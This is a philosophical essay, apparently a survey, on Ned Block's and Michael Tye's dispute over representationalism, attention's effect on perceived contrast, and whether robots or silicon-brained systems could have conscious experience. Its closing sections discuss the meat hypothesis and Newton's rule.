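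Block defends premise 2 against the objection that one of the looks must be wrong. If one were, he argues, some particular distribution of attention would have to give accurate perception, and nothing could determine which. Attention has no clear boundary. Brain-imaging studies he cites found that attending to one place affects visual processing far away from it, and other tasks compete for the same resources. If accurate vision took a fixed amount of attention, someone talking on the phone might see nothing accurately. Block compares the case to loudness. Two equally intense sounds can differ in loudness because of their frequency or duration, and neither is an illusion.

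One could answer that vision is usually off by a few points of contrast, whatever we attend to. An error of six points is far smaller than the massive error about colour that Tye finds incredible. But this answer is awkward for Tye because, on his theory of content, a state represents what it tracks under normal conditions, so it can't normally be wrong. A representationalist with another theory of content could accept the small errors and reject premise 2.

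### Could the experience represent a range?

A tracking theory would naturally say that experience represents ranges of contrast. If an attended 22% patch and an unattended 28% patch can look the same, then the state underlying that look tracks a range that includes both. In Block's illustrative figures, your experience might represent the 22% patch as having between 16% and 28% contrast when you attend to the central point, and between 22% and 34% when you attend to the patch. Both ranges include 22%, so both experiences are accurate.

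Block objects that the look isn't vague in the way the content is supposed to be. Attention also makes the gap in a C-shaped figure look wider, and the figure need not be fuzzy. It doesn't help to say that the content is just unspecific, as "red" is less specific than "scarlet". People can detect contrast differences of about two percentage points, so patches at 16% and 28% contrast look plainly different, and "somewhere between 16% and 28%" doesn't describe a single way for a patch to look. Block compares it to "rectangular or triangular or circular", which doesn't describe a single look either.

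Perhaps the vagueness lies in how the experience represents rather than in what it represents. Tye had used this distinction to explain why watching a sharp film without your glasses differs from watching a blurred film with them on. Block replies that the picture looks equally fuzzy in both cases, whereas the patch and the C need not look fuzzy.

Premise 5 depends on the assumption that an experience of a range would have to look vague. A speedometer that is accurate only to within 5 mph represents a range of speeds, yet its pointer has a definite position. This comparison helps Block more than Tye, though, because the definite position belongs to the pointer and not to the speed. Block similarly accepts that the content of the experience may be a range, and treats the definite look as the way the experience presents that content. Tye identifies the look with the property represented, so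 he has to find the definiteness in that property.

This argument does not refute the more modest representationalist claim that experiences with the same content must have the same character. Block concedes that he has not produced two experiences with the same content and different characters, or the reverse.

*Against Block on Attention and Mental Paint* argues that Block faces the same puzzle. People judge the patches equal in one case and unequal in the other, and the natural explanation is that their experiences represent the left patch as having a different contrast in each case. Anyone who accepts this, representationalist or not, must say either that there is an illusion or that the experiences represent a range of contrasts. Block's evidence that the look is precise is that the gap in the C doesn't appear fuzzy. If that rules out an imprecise look, it also seems to rule out the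 imprecise content that Block needs.

Block can answer by distinguishing two senses of "looks", as he did in 1996. In one sense, how a thing looks is how the experience represents it, and in the other it is what the experience is like. The gap could then look precise in the second sense only. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Block relies on inversion cases such as Inverted Earth to argue that how a thing looks can differ in one sense while staying the same in the other. If he needs the distinction here, the argument from attention depends partly on those thought experiments.

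### Does attention change how much contrast we see?

*Attention and Mental Primer* rejects premise 1. It argues that attending to an object changes its salience (how much it stands out), not its apparent contrast, size or speed. Psychologists had already raised a similar worry, that people who can't tell which of two patches has more contrast may pick the one that stands out. Some researchers therefore asked participants whether the patches were the same or different, and Schneider and Komlos concluded in 2008 that attention biases decisions without altering appearance. Two years later, Anton-Erxleben, Abrams and Carrasco found an effect on apparent contrast with both kinds of question.

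Other results also count against a mere bias in people's answers:

- The effect was just as large when the experimenters asked about the *lower*-contrast patch, although a habit of choosing the cued side should then have worked the other way.
- It disappeared when they lengthened the gap between dot and patches from 53 to 500 milliseconds, by which time involuntary attention has faded.
- Störmer and colleagues (2009) drew attention with a sound and found a boost of about five points for a 22% patch. The boost was larger in people with more activity in early visual areas.
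- Staring at a tilted grating makes a vertical one look tilted the other way, and more so if the first grating has high contrast. Ling and Carrasco (2006) found that attending to a 70% grating had the same effect as raising its contrast to between 81% and 84%.

These experiments make it likely that attention affects visual processing and not just people's choices. Block admits that part of the effect could still be unconscious, because the patches appear so briefly, and he invites readers to try it on a printed pair. He reports that when he tries it, nothing seems to be really changing in contrast. William James made a similar observation in 1890, writing that we attribute such changes to our attention and go on perceiving the object as the same. This is roughly what one would expect if only salience changed.

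Block's best evidence against the salience account concerns timing. Stelmach and Herdman (1991) let people adjust the interval between two dots, as often as they liked, until the dots seemed simultaneous. The unattended dot had to come about 40 milliseconds earlier. Such careful adjustments are hard to explain as a preference for whichever dot stands out. The case for contrast is less secure, but Block has not given it up, and he titled his 2019 reply to Carrasco "Attention Affects Appearance".

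Tye would still have a problem if only salience changed. *Attention and Mental Primer* calls salience "mental primer", something similar to mental paint, and argues that it too poses difficulties for representationalism. Tye might reply that the experience accurately represents the patch as standing out to the viewer. But the patch stands out to her partly because of where her attention is, so introspection would then reveal something about her own mind, which Tye's strong version of transparency rules out.

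### Block's later arguments

In 2015 Block offered another argument, based on a principle about precision. Suppose two colours look the same at the edge of your vision and different when you look straight at them. According to the principle, your experience of colour must then be more precise in the centre than at the edge, in the way that experiencing something as crimson is more precise than experiencing it as red. *Against Block on Attention and Mental Paint* replies that Block gives representationalists too little reason to accept this. They could say, for instance, that at the edge you see both colours as the same precise shade, and are wrong about at least one of them. Even Fink, who is drawn to arguments against representationalism, suspects in *On the notion of “phenomenal precision”* that this notion has "a few shady facets".

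Block first gave a different argument in 1999, based on variation between people with normal colour vision. The light-sensitive cells in their eyes differ slightly, partly with sex and age, and women tend to see men's matches between an orange light and a red-green mixture as too red or too green. In their *Introduction* to a 2019 volume on Block's work, Pautz and Stoljar describe a colour chip that looks pure blue to Jack and greenish blue to Jill. Block thinks it would be arbitrary to call either of them abnormal. He concludes that they represent the chip's colour alike and differ only in their colour qualia, which he takes to be features of their brain states. But vision can be normal without being exactly right, so a representationalist can say that Jack or Jill is slightly wrong about the shade, even if nobody can find out which.

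Block's view of shape is closer to representationalism. Pautz and Stoljar report that he is open to the idea that some visual experiences, such as those of circles, necessarily have a certain spatial content. He calls this "weak representationism". On his view, a brain that had always been in a vat could have the experience you have when you look at a tomato, provided it was in the right state. It would then seem to the brain that something round was there, even though round things had never normally caused that state. A tracking theory can't explain how the state comes to represent roundness. So Block and Tye may agree that an experience of a circle must represent something round, but would still disagree about what gives it that content.

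## Could an artificial system's functions and representations fix what its experience is like?

A robot with a silicon brain might sort, name and react to colours as we do. We can ask whether it has any experience at all and, if it does, whether red looks to it as it does to us. These are Block's questions about what makes a state conscious and what makes one conscious state differ from another, applied to a machine.

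### What Tye's earlier theories imply

In his theories of 1995 and 2009, Tye explains whether a robot has an experience, and what that experience is like, without mentioning what the robot is made of. On these theories, if one of the robot's states nonconceptually represents the redness of a tomato and is poised to affect what the robot believes and decides, then the robot has an experience, and red looks the same to the robot as it does to us.

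A machine could sort colours well without having states that are poised, in Tye's sense, to influence beliefs and desires. In an interview with Daniel Oppenheimer (2026), *How Can We Tell if a Machine is Conscious?*, Tye gives the example of leeches, whose receptors steer them towards prey automatically, as an automatic door opens when someone stands in front of it. He thinks leeches have no experiences, because no beliefs, desires or decisions come between the stimulus and the movement. A robot whose camera directly triggered the word "red" would be like the leech. To meet Tye's condition, it would have to see that a tomato is red, want a ripe one, and pick it for that reason.

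A robot's program doesn't determine what its states represent. Suppose two robots run the same program, one on Earth and the other on Inverted Earth, where ripe tomatoes are green. The second robot has colour-inverting filters over its cameras, so the same signals reach both processors. If a state represents whatever usually causes it in the robot's surroundings, the state that ripe tomatoes cause represents red in the first robot and green in the second. On Tye's theory, tomatoes then look different to the two robots, although their processors are doing the same thing.

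The answer changes if normal conditions are the ones the makers designed the robot for. If they designed both robots for Earth and added the filters later, the filters count as interference and both robots represent red. If the filters were always part of the second robot's design, the two robots represent different colours. Either way, someone who knew everything about the program would still need to know about the robot's surroundings or its past to tell which colour it represents.

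Tye came to deny that Swampman has experiences, and a robot has no evolutionary history either. We have to infer from what Tye says about other cases whether design or training could take the place of that history. In his example, a speedometer represents speed because of its design, which suggests that an engineer could give a robot's state the function of indicating red. But in *Naturalizing the Mind* (1995), Dretske counted a representation as an experience only if it got its function naturally, rather than from designers and users.

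Training is a better candidate than design for giving a robot's internal states their functions. Engineers choose what the robot should learn, but they needn't assign a function to any particular state. A state that responds to red survives repeated correction because it helps the robot tell red things from others, much as in animal learning. If that kind of history is enough, the robot could have experiences. A second robot that acquired identical settings through a freak memory fault would behave the same way but have no experiences, like Swampman.

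### Commander Data

Block thinks that an experience's functional role and content together do not always determine what it is like. If he is right, the fact that the robot matches us in both respects does not settle either question about it.

His own example is Commander Data, named after the android in *Star Trek*. Ian Phillips (2020), in a review of *Blockheads! Essays on Ned Block's Philosophy of Mind and Consciousness*, explains that Data has a silicon-chip brain but is a functional duplicate of a human being. The duplication is superficial because it covers only the causal relations that everyday psychology recognises. Data's pain makes him want it to stop, for instance, but the processing between the pain and the desire may be nothing like ours. A deeper duplicate would also share every causal relation that a complete scientific psychology describes.

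Block argued in 2002 that we don't know how to find out whether Data is conscious. Data acts as if he were, but we can't tell whether the physical differences between him and us matter. Brian McLaughlin disagrees, arguing that we could generalise from ourselves to Data only if superficial function were all there is to consciousness. Since he thinks it isn't, he takes Data's different physiology as a reason to deny that Data is conscious. That goes further than Block's argument. If we don't know which of our properties matter to consciousness, Data's lack of one of them is only weak evidence that he isn't conscious.

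The second question might be hard to answer even for other people. On Sean Carroll's *Mindscape* podcast (2026), Block described "pseudonormal" colour vision, a possibility that Martine Nida-Rümelin had raised. Two of the three kinds of cone in the eye, the ones that mainly distinguish red from green, normally contain different pigments. One genetic condition puts the first pigment in both kinds, and another puts the second in both. Either alone causes red-green colour blindness. Someone with both conditions would have the pigments swapped, and Block says calculations show that such people exist. They would sort and name colours much as everyone else does. But on certain currently untestable assumptions about how the cones connect to later processing, red things would look to them the way green things look to others.

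Tye could reply that in these people the swapped signals represent the colours that normally cause them, so red things look red to them. His answer about the robot would then depend on the same account of normal conditions that caused him trouble over Inverted Earth.

### Replacing neurons with chips

In a popular argument for conscious machines, surgeons replace a person's neurons one by one with silicon chips that do the same job. David Chalmers argued in the 1990s that she would still be conscious at the end. If her experience faded along the way, the chips would preserve her beliefs and behaviour, so she would sincerely insist that a tomato looked bright red when it looked faintly pink to her or didn't look any way at all. Chalmers thinks it very implausible that a rational, attentive person could be so wrong about her own experience.

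Tye accepts this conclusion in "Homunculi Heads and Silicon Chips" (2019), but he compares the case with two that Block invented in 1978. In the first, the Homunculus Head, a billion people exchange radio messages to run an artificial body as a brain would. Tye is sure that this system has no experiences. He likens it to a large corporation and says it would "hardly be tragic" if the body fell into a coma. In the second, aliens smaller than elementary particles build spacecraft that behave like the atoms we know, and these gradually come to make up most of your body. Tye thinks you would stay conscious.

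According to Phillips, Tye infers that history makes a difference to experience and that function alone is not enough. The woman with the chips and the person made of spacecraft both started out as ordinary human beings, but the Homunculus Head did not. Phillips points out that the inference works only if all three systems match our functioning equally well. If the Homunculus Head is only a superficial duplicate, its different psychology could explain why it lacks experience, without any appeal to history. If instead each person in the system does the work of one neuron, the system is much less like a corporation, and it's harder to see why Tye is so confident that it feels nothing.

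In his reply, "Fading Qualia", Block complains that Tye appeals to "plausibility" at every crucial point, and counts ten variants of the word. Block agrees that the Homunculus Head has no experiences, but his reason is that it lacks the biological mechanisms that underlie ours. He also rejects the assumption that people can't be massively wrong about their own experience. For example, some patients who are paralysed on one side sincerely deny it.

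The patients are an imperfect parallel, because their brain damage could explain their mistake, whereas the woman with the chips reasons and attends as well as ever. Still, Tye can't easily say that such errors are impossible, since his views in 2000 implied that the traveller on Inverted Earth makes them every day.

Tye described the chips to Oppenheimer as having wires for inputs and outputs and passing messages in just the same way as the neurons they replace. But real neurons also release chemicals into the fluid around them, and Block, Rosa Cao and Peter Godfrey-Smith have doubted that silicon could duplicate everything a neuron does. A chip that copied only the electrical messages would leave out some of what neurons do. If a device copied the chemistry as well, it might preserve the mechanism that Block suspects is necessary for consciousness, and then its success would not be evidence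 that an ordinary computer could be conscious.

### Block's meat hypothesis

Block develops this suspicion in "Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?" (2026). He distinguishes a role (a pattern of causes and effects) from its realizer (whatever carries out the pattern). For example, electrical relays and mechanical gears can both add numbers. In us, consciousness occurs together with certain computational roles and biological realizers, and Block says we don't know whether it depends on the roles, the realizers or both. The "meat hypothesis" is that the realizers matter. These realizers are "subcomputational", meaning that they carry out the brain's computations but aren't part of the computational description.

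Some processes occur in anything that implements the right computations, and Block told Carroll that reasoning is arguably one of them. But a computer can simulate water freezing without anything in it turning to ice. Block thinks we don't know whether consciousness is like reasoning or like freezing.

Block's candidate for the crucial mechanism is electrochemical signalling. In our brains, signals travel electrically within a neuron, and most pass chemically to the next one. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) describes the evolutionary evidence Block uses. Research from 2023 suggests that comb jellies were the first animals, and that at one stage of life their nervous system is entirely electrical except where it meets the sense organs and muscles. The strong candidates for consciousness, including insects, octopuses and mammals, come from other lines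 and have electrochemical nervous systems.

This is weak evidence, and Block calls it speculation. He told Carroll that newer findings may count against comb jellies having come first. Even if they did come first, chemical signalling may simply have made animals better at learning, or at inhibiting one signal with another, and so allowed more complicated behaviour. In that case chemical signalling would matter because of its function, which a computer might perform by other means. Block considers both suggestions, but SelfAwarePatterns' *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025), a blog post on the paper, notes that he admits electrical connections can inhibit too.

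The post's main objection, shared by the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau, is that Block hasn't identified a mechanism that explains anything about consciousness. It adds that every realizer has its own causal role at a lower level, so the dispute may be about which level of function matters. Block could accept much of this. He told Carroll that, unlike the neuroscientist Anil Seth, he cares about mechanisms and not materials, and that something with similar mechanisms might be built from a different substance. On that view, the robot's silicon doesn't count against it, and a robot with artificial electrochemical neurons would be a better candidate than one with a digital processor. But the hypothesis would still contradict the claim that matching our psychology is enough, because two robots could match our psychology equally well and differ in mechanism.

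Eric Schwitzgebel's *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* (2026) describes another way biology could matter. Familiar kinds of computer may be unable to achieve some broad functional or behavioural sophistication that consciousness requires, for instance because they lack a metabolism. This would be a reason to doubt that anyone could build a robot that matches us. Block's hypothesis is more troubling for Tye's earlier theories because it allows that the robot could match us and still have no experiences.

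Block thinks the choice between roles and realizers also affects how we should think about animals. A sophisticated AI system looks like a better candidate for consciousness than a simple animal if we generalise from our computations, but a worse one if we generalise from our biological mechanisms. He told Carroll that he has no reason to favour either basis and would give each a probability of 50%. He takes a side in a second 2026 paper, "A Speculative Argument against Consciousness in AI (and Perhaps Some Invertebrates)", which replies to Seth's *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*.

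### Tye's change of view in 2021

By the time he wrote *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* (2021), Tye no longer believed that function and content are enough for consciousness. He argues in the book that consciousness has no borderline cases. A state may be faintly or confusedly conscious, but there is either something it is like to be in it or there isn't. The physical and functional properties that might explain consciousness do have borderline cases. For example, it can be indeterminate whether a state is available enough to the rest of the mind to count as poised. Tye concludes that the usual physicalist account is incomplete and proposes that the basic constituents of matter have a further property, which he calls consciousness*. He still explains the differences between experiences by what they represent.

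This affects whether the robot has experiences more than what they are like. If it has experiences, what they represent still determines how red looks to it. But a poised state that represents red no longer guarantees an experience, because in a world whose particles lacked the extra property, an exact functional duplicate of the robot, or of one of us, would feel nothing. In the actual world, this gives no special reason to doubt that machines have experiences. Silicon chips and neurons are made of the same kinds of particles, so if all basic matter has the property, the robot's brain has it too.

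It remains unclear why the property should add up to an experience in a brain or a robot but not in a stone. Tye can appeal to poise and representation, but he then needs to explain how these unite the particles' property into one experience. Block made a similar complaint about panpsychism, the view that everything is a little bit conscious, when he told Carroll that it merely replaces the original problem with the problem of how the little bits combine.

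### Newton's rule

Tye still thinks machines can be conscious, and he answered "Yes" when Oppenheimer asked him. His earlier paper *How Can We Tell if a Machine is Conscious?* (2024) sets out a method for judging particular cases, which is meant to deliver "rational preference" rather than certainty. The method uses what he calls Newton's rule. If an effect has had the same cause every time we could check, it is rational to believe that a new instance has that cause too, unless we have evidence of a relevant difference.

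Tye applies this first to pain. People in pain pull away from what hurts them, but they also make trade-offs, putting up with the pain if what they are doing is valuable enough to them. When another animal shows this whole cluster of behaviour, Tye thinks it's rational to prefer the view that the animal feels pain. He then imagines a robot with a neural network in its head that receives sights, sounds and information about forces on its body. If it behaves as we do when its body is damaged, we should at least take seriously the idea that it is in pain.

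Tye says behaviour isn't enough, however, because in us pain produces behaviour by way of beliefs, desires and decisions. We also have to find out whether the robot forms internal representations that affect what it does, or whether it is "just behaving in a purely statistical way". A network could do both, since it can learn to represent things by fitting statistics. But the requirement does exclude Block's best-known counterexample to the Turing test, a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an impossibly large table that programmers filled in beforehand.

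How a machine learned its behaviour can also weaken the inference. If the colour robot learned from human writing to call red "warm" and to say that sunsets move it, we can explain why it says these things without mentioning how red looks to it. Block told Carroll that he would find a machine much more convincing if it expressed a first-person point of view after training on material that contained none.

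A more basic difficulty is that Newton's rule doesn't specify how to describe the cause. Every time we have confirmed that pain caused the behaviour, the cause has been both a state with a certain role and an electrochemical process in a nervous system. Tye answers that brains vary widely across the animal kingdom, and that we don't deny that animals have experiences because of this. But the animals he has in mind, such as mammals, fish and some insects, all have electrochemical nervous systems. They show that consciousness may persist across many differences between brains, but not that it persists without an electrochemical nervous system, which is the difference Block is asking about.

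Tye therefore needs his other answer, the chip replacement. He told Oppenheimer that if a person's visual experience would survive the replacement, silicon can support consciousness, and he asked why we shouldn't then say the same of individuals built from scratch with silicon brains. His 2019 chapter suggests a reason not to. It uses history to explain why the person with the chips is conscious and the Homunculus Head isn't, and a robot built from scratch has no human past. Tye could say that training gives the robot the right sort of history, but the chip replacement doesn't show that, because the person was conscious before the surgery.

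Newton's rule helps even less with how red looks to the robot. The rule relies on the same effect having had the same cause in the cases we have checked. If pseudonormal people do see red and green the other way round, the same sorting and naming of colours already has two different causes in humans, and we can't tell from the robot's behaviour which of the two the robot shares.
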